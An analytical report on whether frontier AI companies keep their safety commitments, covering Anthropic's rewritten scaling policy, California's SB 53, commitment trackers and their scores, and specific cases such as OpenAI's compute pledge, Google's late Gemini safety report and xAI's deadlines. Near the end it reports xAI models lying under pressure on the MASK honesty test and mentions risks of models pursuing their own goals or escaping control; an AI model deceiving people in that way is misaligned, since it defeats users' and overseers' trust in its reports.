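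His account shows that a severe consequence makes a promise look strong, but also gives a company that decides whether the trigger has occurred a strong reason to decide that it hasn't. Anthropic dealt with this by softening the consequence. It could also have tried to give the decision to someone outside the company.

Gallagher, whose article draws on the Midas Project's tracking of AI companies' policies, prefers outside control. She compares safety frameworks to company accounts. In the United States, an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board, because nobody would trust companies to write the rules for their own audits. She thinks AI needs independent standards as well as independent auditors, since an auditor who checks a company against an empty policy will find that it complied. She acknowledges policy writer Dean Ball's counterargument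 that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

Gallagher also reports allegations that OpenAI, Google and xAI breached their frameworks, but she considers Anthropic's case the most important because the company changed its rule openly, and existing laws do little to prevent such changes.

### A prediction from 2024

In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that policies like the RSP "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that a company at the frontier needs billions of dollars from investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not accept safety commitments that reduce their returns. They concluded that even a company that starts out caring about safety must act much like one that cares only about profit.

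They were right that the promise to pause would not last. Anthropic's explanation, that it couldn't stop while competitors continued, is close to theirs. But "discarded" is too strong for the policy as a whole. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve the weapons safeguards it introduced under the old rule in May 2025, and that the rule pushed it to build them.

Karnofsky disputes the idea that Anthropic abandoned its principles under pressure. He says a company pausing alone was never a main goal of such policies, and that earlier versions of the RSP had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He also wanted to make the change well before the rule forced a pause, because a last-minute change would have set a worse example.

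Anthropic rewrote its policy before the old rule forced it to stop, but its models were getting closer to some of the thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, it said that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, though ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing that threshold would have required a written case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, and Anthropic had already chosen to publish a report on that risk. The promise was becoming inconvenient, as Hermle and Leicht expected, but an outsider can't tell from this whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sincere.

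### What firm wording can do

The 2023 promise to pause would have satisfied most careful readers, but it lasted 29 months. Firm wording shows what a company has promised but not how long it will keep the promise, because a fragile commitment can be written as clearly as a genuine one.

Firm wording is still useful because it lets outsiders see when a lab weakens a commitment. Anthropic's original promise was clear, so they could tell what the company had removed. If Anthropic had promised only to "take appropriate action", it could have given up the idea of pausing without changing the policy's text.

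METR found provisions for updating the policy in all twelve frameworks, so a reader learns little from whether a company can change its policy and more from the rules for changing it. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. A company that wanted its promises to last could give six months' notice of any weaker version, or let an outside body veto it. An outsider can ask any lab whether it would accept either condition.

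### The Frontier Compliance Framework

California's SB 53 obliges Anthropic to follow its Frontier Compliance Framework, not its RSP. Anthropic published the framework as a separate document shortly before the law took effect in January 2026.

According to Gallagher, the new document is much thinner than the RSP and defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic therefore had detailed promises in a voluntary policy and vaguer ones in the document that the state can enforce. Gallagher sees this as an attempt to minimize Anthropic's legal commitments.

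Anthropic gives a more ordinary explanation in the RSP. Laws such as SB 53 define catastrophic risk with specific thresholds, while the RSP uses the term in its plain sense. The company also wants the RSP to focus on its most important measures instead of covering every legal duty.

That is a reasonable argument for having two documents, but it doesn't explain why the enforceable one should commit the company to less. Legal caution might explain it, since a company that faces penalties for missing a target has a reason to set fewer targets, even if it intends to meet them. The law may therefore have made Anthropic's promises both more binding and less ambitious.

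Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to the safety framework the law requires must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. If its more detailed promises are in a separate voluntary policy, it can weaken them without changing the required framework. An outsider who finds an impressive clause can ask the company, "Is this in the document that the law requires you to follow?"

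### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some promises depend on what other companies do. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

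This clause is sensible in that OpenAI may achieve little by withholding dangerous help that anyone can already get from a rival's model. But the requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's is weaker than it sounds. If OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a careless rival's rate 2, OpenAI could go down to 3 and still meet that condition. The main protection is then the limit on overall risk, and OpenAI judges whether it has kept to that limit. The public acknowledgement is the easiest part for an outsider to check.

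The clause about rivals in version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy describes when the company must delay a highly capable model, whereas OpenAI's describes when it may do less.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
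| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own risk reduction matches or exceeds theirs |
| A competitor is close behind or ahead and can't make that argument | No promise to delay, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

The last row describes the situation Kaplan had in mind, with competitors "blazing ahead". Anthropic's firmest promises to delay therefore don't apply in a situation it considers likely enough to have rewritten its policy for. If it went ahead then because rivals were creating the risk anyway, it would have to publish its comparison with them and describe what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

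Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Outsiders know even less about its rivals' unreleased models, so they could rarely show that Anthropic had broken these promises. They can still ask, "Which of these situations do you think you are in today?" From the answer, they would learn whether any promise to delay currently applies.

### Offers to hold back if others do

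Leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all talked in 2026 about holding back together, but they meant different things. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too.

Taken literally, this condition for pausing is nearly impossible to meet, since a single company anywhere could prevent it by continuing. The statement also doesn't specify who would confirm that everyone had stopped, or how long the pause would last. It is still worth something, because a leader who refused even on those terms would be telling the public that competition was not the only obstacle.

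Two labs can each promise to pause if the other does, and both can keep that promise without ever pausing. Treaties often avoid this problem by taking effect once enough countries have ratified them, so that no country has to go first. A reporter could name five companies and ask each lab, "Will you sign a pause agreement today if it takes effect only once these five companies have signed?" If a lab replies that competition law could forbid such a deal between rivals, the reporter could ask whether the lab has sought permission from the authorities.

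OpenAI made a more detailed proposal on 30 November 2026. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before each increase in those abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman and Brockman said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

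According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), the trigger for limits could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A numerical trigger would be easier to recognise than a "significant" risk, provided the labs agreed on who measures perplexity and on which text. But the labs haven't agreed on a trigger, so the proposal doesn't restrict OpenAI's next launch.

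The limits are also meant to loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, so the most important question about the proposal may be who could loosen them. If any lab could do so alone, the limits would last only until one lab wanted to go further. Requiring an outside body's agreement would make them stronger than anything in the labs' current frameworks.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely, but the company itself would make that judgement. He does want AI development to slow down. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei favours pauses in training until developers have matching safeguards,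 and that he suggested Congress could let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted. On this point his proposal is stronger than Anthropic's policy, which leaves the decision with the company.

Amodei also announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks, but reporters differed on what it was delaying. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, wrote that the company had pushed back the model's training, while Johnson described a delay to its release and limits on its use by staff. Amodei mentioned recent delays of both kinds in his essay, so the reporters may have been describing different decisions. Outsiders can see when a model comes out but not when its training begins, so they have reason to ask Anthropic which step it has delayed.

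The delay shows that a company may do more than its policy requires. Amodei described it as proactive, not a response to an incident. In February Karnofsky had written that he didn't expect this kind of policy to make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own. Six weeks may not be significant, but investors didn't punish Anthropic for it, as Hermle and Leicht might have predicted. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors might react differently to a year-long delay.

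Anthropic is offering to do much less on its own than it wants the law to require of everyone. Amodei proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try a 14-day wait.

Outsiders can follow up twice in January 2027. Anthropic says it could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, so a reporter can ask what evidence satisfied it, or what was missing. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15. Readers can check whether it appears on time and then apply the six questions to it.

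## Checking promises against the public record

Reading one company's safety policy closely can take an afternoon, and the Seoul commitments alone have twenty signatories. Commitment trackers are projects that do part of this work for the public, by recording what labs promised and checking the public record for whether they did it. Most trackers publish a score or grade, which is easy to quote but also to misread. Anthropic, for example, scored 80% with one project and 34% with another.

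### From a promise to a score

Building a tracker starts with collecting promises in their exact words, which can mean searching years of announcements, policies and testimony. Stein-Perlman kept a page of promises on AI Lab Watch, separate from his scores. He announced the page in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments* and asked readers to tell him about any promises he had missed. The next steps are to turn each promise into yes-or-no criteria, search for evidence and score each company. Publishing the reasons for each score lets anyone correct it.

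In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the eight commitments first made at the White House in July 2023. Seven companies signed then, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each worded as in the original text, and judged all sixteen companies yes or no on each one, making 480 judgements.

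The researchers counted only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each score depended on what the company chose to publish. They read the companies' main documents, then ran the same query for every company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service, and reviewed the pages it found. Two of the researchers scored every item separately, recording a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, and the whole team discussed the other 117.

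The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with four, or 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues say their own findings largely agree with that article's. A few enquiries from a journalist thus gave much the same picture as the study, although the study covered more companies in far more detail.

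### One promise followed through

The third White House commitment was to protect the weights of unreleased models. Wang and colleagues divided it into three indicators.

| Indicator | Companies that satisfied it |
|---|---|
| Stores and works with the weights in a secure environment | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Has a programme to detect threats from insiders | Anthropic |
| Limits access to staff whose jobs require it | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

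Anthropic got the point on insiders because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentioned an insider risk programme. It missed the point on access because the policy described tools for managing access but didn't specifically say that those tools restricted access to the weights.

The sixteen companies earned eight of the 48 available points, an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI.

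Those figures come from the study's abstract, but its tables give Palantir all three points for protecting weights, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. The main text inconsistently reports the 23% average alongside eleven zeros. It also gives Palantir an overall score of 37%, which fits only if the company earned none of those points, so 17% is probably the intended figure. The overall average is 53% either way.

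A company scores zero if the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it kept its promise, even if the company kept it. The companies promised to protect their weights but not to describe how, and describing too much could help a thief. Suppose, for illustration, that twelve of the sixteen companies protect their weights properly and five of those twelve publish adequate evidence of it. Eleven companies then score zero, including seven that kept their promise. A zero would therefore lower the probability of proper protection from 75% to 64%.

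Still, at least one company satisfied each indicator in public. Wang and colleagues conclude that the others could probably say more without weakening their security.

A zero is more serious when the promise was to publish something, because a company can't keep that promise by doing the work in private. The sixth commitment included publishing the safety evaluations of new models, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI satisfied that indicator. The remaining excuse is that the commitments covered only some models. The July 2023 signatories made them only for models more powerful than the best then available, and the September signatories only for models more powerful than their own previous best. The researchers scored each company's flagship model, so a company whose flagship wasn't covered could get a zero without having broken its word.

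### How much depends on the scorer

The two scorers initially disagreed on an average of about seven of the 30 indicators per company. Two people answering yes or no by coin toss would agree half the time, so the scorers' 76% agreement is about midway between guessing and perfect consistency. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft finished in that order, one indicator apart, so the order of the top four means little. The gap between them and Apple is too large to be an accident of scoring.

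The companies' order also depends on how the commitments are weighted. Seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting, while only two cover third-party reporting of flaws. If every commitment counts equally instead, Microsoft ranks above Google.

Much of the disagreement came from vague promises. In the seventh commitment, the companies "commit generally" to goals such as advancing privacy and protecting children. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though, as the researchers acknowledge, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They credited constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. They were stricter with Adobe, whose research on fairness in AI they didn't count as safety research. Another team could reasonably have reversed both decisions.

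Some companies made promises that barely applied to them. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, but many of them make no audio or images to mark. Amazon got the audio point because its Nova models didn't produce audio. When only the eight companies that make such content are counted, the average falls from 92% to 84%. The opposite problem arose with model weights, since a company that develops few models could score zero for not describing how it protected them.

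The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Some of this gap comes from the scoring, because the researchers accepted membership as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information. Those two can account for at most seven of the 34 percentage points.

### What the other trackers measure

Other projects ask different questions, and some have stopped.

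| Project | What it measures | Last known update |
|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | What seven companies do about extreme risks, whether or not they promised it | September 2025 |
| AI Safety Claims | Whether companies' reports on dangerous abilities support their conclusions | September 2025 |
| Seoul Tracker | Whether the sixteen Seoul signatories published adequate safety frameworks | Graded in February 2025, and still online in March 2026 |
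| Watchtower | Changes to companies' published policies | Still online in March 2026 |
| SaferAI's ratings | How strong the written safety frameworks are | July 2026 |
| AI Safety Index | Safety practices in general, at nine companies | July 2026 |

Stein-Perlman ran both AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims. On AI Lab Watch, he weighted his criteria by how important he thought they were and how much they revealed, and he called the scores and weights "largely judgment calls". When he announced a rebuilt version in 2025, a reader asked what a score of 50% or 100% meant. Stein-Perlman had already said in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

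AI Safety Claims required more expertise, since judging a biology test usually means understanding it. Its author's article *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives his verdict in its title. But a lay reader can notice some of the faults he found, such as a conclusion given without reasons. OpenAI had said that its models didn't meaningfully help novices create biological threats, and according to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, it gave no justification.

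Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, saying he might return to it or hand it to someone else. Its scores therefore predate Anthropic's February 2026 decision to replace its promise to pause. Anyone who quotes a tracker should check its date, particularly when one person did all the work.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, built the Seoul Tracker and Watchtower. The Seoul signatories had until 10 February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Nine days after that deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of their commitments. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

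Anyone can check whether a framework exists, but the grades also reflect the Midas Project's opinion of its contents. The group considered every company's risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, nonetheless cites the tracker in its account of the summits. In March 2026, thirteen months after the deadline, The Midas Project's homepage still carried the line that it "has now arrived". The tracker may therefore be out of date, and its entries are worth checking against the companies' own websites.

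Watchtower tracks changes in the wording of policies. It can reveal that a company has removed a sentence, which someone reading only the current version would miss, but not whether the company had been following it.

**SaferAI's ratings.** SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in risk management, compares safety frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Total scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

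These scores measure how good the promises are on paper. A company could score well and still ignore its framework, or score badly and be careful in practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not act as their documents say, and that low scores may be natural in an industry with so little experience of managing these risks.

They also calculated that a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This is a more useful comparison than 100%, because a company can't easily call a promise impractical when a competitor has already made it. For example, Anthropic scored 75% on having an executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. An outsider can ask any other lab who holds that job.

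### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Index covers the widest range of conduct. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators for nine companies, including the companies' answers to its survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance, and information sharing.

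The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas, with a C worth 2.0 points and a C+ worth 2.3.

| Company | Overall grade | Points | Previous edition | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C |
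| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

One passage in the Index gives OpenAI a C+, but the Index's scorecard and Axios both give it a C, and its score of 2.28 is just short of a C+. With margins this small, one reviewer changing their mind could move a company up or down a grade. The institute also added two indicators in this edition, on safety incidents and military use, so a lower grade than last time doesn't prove that a company's conduct got worse.

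The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means that the experts agreed or that some gave a B and others a D. Not every expert graded every area, and the panel includes campaigners as well as academics. The institute concedes that their backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

The panel found that the top four companies had weakened their promises to pause. Outsiders can check this finding more easily than the grades, because they can compare the old and new texts. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet Anthropic's framework received the highest grade of the nine. The two judgements are compatible, because the grade is for the framework as it stands and the criticism is about how it changed.

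The Index also reports that reassuring statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match their companies' commercial and political actions. It calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". A reporter who only interviewed the chief executive would miss this mismatch, but could find some of it by comparing the interview with the company's position on a particular bill.

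### How the same companies rank

The table compares results for five companies. The AI Lab Watch figures are simple averages of its seven category scores, without Stein-Perlman's weights. The SaferAI figures are from its July 2025 ratings.

| Company | White House study | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 26% | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 16% | 33% | C |
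| Google or Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 5% | 22% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | 5% | 18% | F |

Anthropic leads on three of the four and trails OpenAI by one indicator on the fourth. Google DeepMind is second on AI Lab Watch but behind Meta in SaferAI's ratings. An outsider can be fairly confident that Anthropic publishes more evidence of safety work than xAI, but much less confident about whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind deserves second place.

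The agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, which also supplied evidence, and it used AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research. The institute's experts did their own grading, but they may have missed anything that SaferAI missed.

Two trackers can give the same company very different scores. Microsoft came fourth of sixteen in the White House study, with 73%, but averaged only 2% on AI Lab Watch. On protecting weights, Microsoft and OpenAI each scored 67% in the White House study and zero on AI Lab Watch. Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence of ordinary precautions, such as limits on access. Stein-Perlman (2025) asked whether companies were preparing to withstand the world's most capable hackers by the time AI greatly speeds up research. A company can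 publish evidence of ordinary precautions and still be far from ready for those hackers.

The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, said it couldn't assess what companies spend on protecting weights because they rarely disclose it. Leaving this out avoids punishing a company for its silence, but a company with terrible security also loses no marks for it. A press officer can truthfully quote whichever project's result is most flattering, so the reader needs to know what that project measured.

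### What a high score leaves open

All these projects reward disclosure. Suppose two companies each do 20 of the 30 things in the White House study, but one publishes evidence of all 20 and the other of only 12. They score 67% and 40%, and the second company could close the gap by publishing more, without changing its practices. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose.

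Disclosure still has value because outsiders can later test a specific published claim. But a lab can easily describe its safety work in general terms whether or not it is sincere, so a high score is weaker evidence of sincerity than it looks. A low score on a promise to publish by a certain date is harder to explain away.

Even when the scores show that a company did what it promised, they can't show whether it would have done so without the promise. All sixteen companies in the White House study reported what their models could do, which companies also do to sell their models. All sixteen got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to the same government consortium.

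The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The earlier group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both groups had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, in which case signing may have changed very little.

A researcher could test whether the commitments made a difference by scoring companies before and after them, and comparing those that signed with similar companies that didn't. Suppose the signatories' scores rose from 40% to 55% while the others' rose from 30% to 43%. The others gained 13 points without signing, so the promise might explain only two of the signatories' 15 points. Even those two might not be due to the promise, because a company is more likely to sign a promise that it already plans to keep.

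Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part and whether the commitment led them to change anything. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches its commitments to its actions, but note that the page doesn't prove Anthropic met their standard. Without waiting for such reports, outsiders can ask a company to name one thing it started doing because it signed, and when it started. If the company names a testing programme it had announced a year before signing, the commitment didn't cause it.

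## Commitments that were broken or bent, and whether a question would have shown it

A tracker's score shows how much a company did, but not whether anyone could have seen a failure coming. Individual cases are better for judging that. For each one, it helps to know what the company promised, what a layperson could have asked beforehand, what answer was available, what happened, and how the company explained itself.

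Most of the failures are of three kinds. Plain non-performance means that the company didn't do what it had promised. A narrow reading means that it chose the interpretation of a vague rule that let it go ahead. A quiet change means that it replaced a promise with a different one without pointing out the difference. (Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause was not a quiet change, because Anthropic announced it.)

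### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this problem over the next four years.

The promise was smaller than it sounded. Stein-Perlman pointed out that the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that outsiders didn't know how much this was. If OpenAI's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 1.25% of the total by July 2027.

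A reporter could have asked, "How much computing power has the team received so far?" OpenAI had published no figure, so only it could have answered. "Are you still committed to the 20%?" would have been a worse question, because OpenAI could have safely said yes until 2027.

In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that it never came close to getting 20%.

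In his answer to the five senators that summer, Altman kept the 20% figure from this promise but applied it to safety efforts in general. That might be more computing power than OpenAI first promised, if he meant a fifth of everything it had by then. But the public could no longer tell how much went to the problem OpenAI had named in 2023.

An honest answer about how much computing had been delivered would have revealed the shortfall months before the team broke up. A refusal to answer would have been harder to interpret, because a lab's computing budget is commercially sensitive.

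### OpenAI's exit agreements

At the end of April 2024, Stein-Perlman published questions that the labs had left unanswered. One was about non-disparagement agreements, which are contracts that forbid someone to criticise a company.

On 17 May, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement of this kind. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned.

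Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI sweeping powers over former employees' equity. OpenAI told former staff it would not enforce the agreements.

OpenAI had not broken an explicit promise here, but in March 2024 it had listed a whistleblower hotline among its governance improvements. People who relied on its staff to speak up would have wanted to know what the staff signed when they left.

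Stein-Perlman had named the right practice less than a month before the story broke, but he could learn almost nothing from the labs' silence about it, since they had ignored the whole list. Ignoring a one-line email containing only this question would have been harder to excuse, because the answer was yes or no and the company's lawyers knew it.

A reporter could also have asked ten former employees, "Are you free to criticise the company?" Those who had signed could not truthfully have said yes, and several replies of "I can't discuss that" would have been revealing.

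The same question would have embarrassed Anthropic too. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. He said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

### A promise that may never have existed

In April 2024, Politico reported that most leading labs had not given the UK's institute the early access they had promised. Other publications repeated the report, and it became a common example of a broken promise.

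Stein-Perlman could not find a good source for the original promise. He suspected that Politico was mistaken, perhaps because the story had changed as people passed it on. He thought the "agreement" may have been only a session on safety testing at the Bletchley Park summit, which produced no specific commitments. But he also hadn't heard anyone at the labs deny making the promise.

None of the labs he asked about it replied. A lab that had promised nothing could have cleared its name by saying so. But the British government had presented the summit as a success, and a lab that wanted good relations with the government might not have wanted to contradict it publicly.

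This case therefore doesn't count as a broken promise unless someone can show that the labs made the promise. The newspaper report and the labs' silence aren't enough to show that. Before accusing a lab, an outsider should ask for the exact wording of its commitment and where it was published.

A lab that gave the institute access may still have limited what testers could learn. According to Stein-Perlman, Google DeepMind let the institute test only a version of its model with safety training and filters in place. Testing that version helps check the safeguards, but it reveals less about what the model could do if someone removed the safeguards. An outsider who asks whether a lab gave access therefore also needs to ask which version the testers received.

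### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google promised three times to publish information about the safety of its models. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports, including safety evaluations, on major public releases that were more powerful than the best existing models. It made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and in Seoul in May 2024.

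On 25 March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to anyone for free. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report.

When Fortune asked about the missing report, a spokesperson replied on 2 April that the model had been tested before its release and that a report was "forthcoming". According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, Google's head of product for Gemini gave TechCrunch a different explanation the next day, saying the company considered the release "experimental". PauseAI campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI.

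Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after the launch, when it relabelled essentially the same model a "preview". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report followed in late June.

Anyone could see on launch day that the safety report was missing. Before launch, an outsider could have found the likely excuse by asking, "If anyone can use a model, do you count it as released?" Answering yes would have ruled out Google's "experimental" defence. If Google had said no, the public would have learned that it might make its most capable model available to everyone before publishing a safety report.

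The promises also failed to say how soon after a release the report had to appear, so Google could argue that it was late by other people's standards but had kept its word. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers tried to close this gap by asking Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model, and to publish its safety evaluations on a set timeline (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

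In Seoul, Google had also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing its models. Fortune asked in April whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the spokesperson's statement didn't address the question. The first version of the model card didn't mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming any.

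Google finally named one of its outside testers on 29 August, in its reply to the lawmakers' letter. It said that the UK institute and other outside testers check its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception", and that it was fulfilling its public commitments.

Google took almost five months to answer, and the answer was better for the company than its silence had suggested. An outsider who had assumed in April that no government had tested the model would apparently have been wrong. The institute or Google may have wanted to keep the arrangement confidential, or the press office may have handled the question badly. Google did not say when the institute did its tests, so a reporter could still ask whether the tests were finished before 25 March.

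PauseAI considers Google's silence an explicit violation of the Seoul promise. That is a reasonable reading, but the promise was vague enough that Google could also say it had promised to describe its general process, not to list the testers of each model.

Google's competitors behaved similarly. OpenAI released Deep Research, a research tool, weeks before publishing its system card, although it gave the newsletter Transformer some information about its safety tests. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model". Critics complained that Meta's report on Llama 4 was short and lacked detail. A reporter who had asked all of these companies the question about launch day would have found several cases worth reporting.

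### xAI's deadline and its limit on dishonesty

At the Seoul deadline in February 2025, xAI published only a draft safety framework that was mostly placeholders. According to Gallagher, who writes about the Midas Project's findings, a more complete version followed in August, six months late.

xAI plainly failed to do what it had committed to, and an outsider could see this by checking the draft against the deadline. In January 2025 a reporter could have asked xAI who was writing the framework and whether a finished version would be ready in time. A vague reply would have been a warning, but the failure became clear anyway when the deadline passed a few weeks later.

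Under the August version, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. The rule was unusually clear because it named a test, a number and a consequence, and most companies' rules don't name all three.

One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit didn't apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models often do. Programmers also have good reason to care whether an assistant lies about testing its work.

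xAI's explanation isn't absurd, because a test built around conversation may be a poor measure of a coding tool. But a company that believed this could have put the exception in the rule. A layperson could have asked on the day the framework came out, "Which of your models does this limit not cover?" The question requires no knowledge of MASK and no guess about what xAI would release next. If xAI had replied "none", it would have had to contradict itself within a week. If it had replied "coding models", outsiders could have objected before the launch.

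xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but since she describes it as just below the limit, it must be the rate of dishonesty.) On a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone can easily move a score by a point or two, so 49% is hardly different from 51%. The model met the limit, but a reader who hears only that it "passed" might not guess that it lied about half the time. It is therefore worth asking for the score as well as the result.

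### Google's Deep Think upgrade

Google promised in its Frontier Safety Framework to re-evaluate a model after any update that brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it upgraded Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with abstract symbols, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

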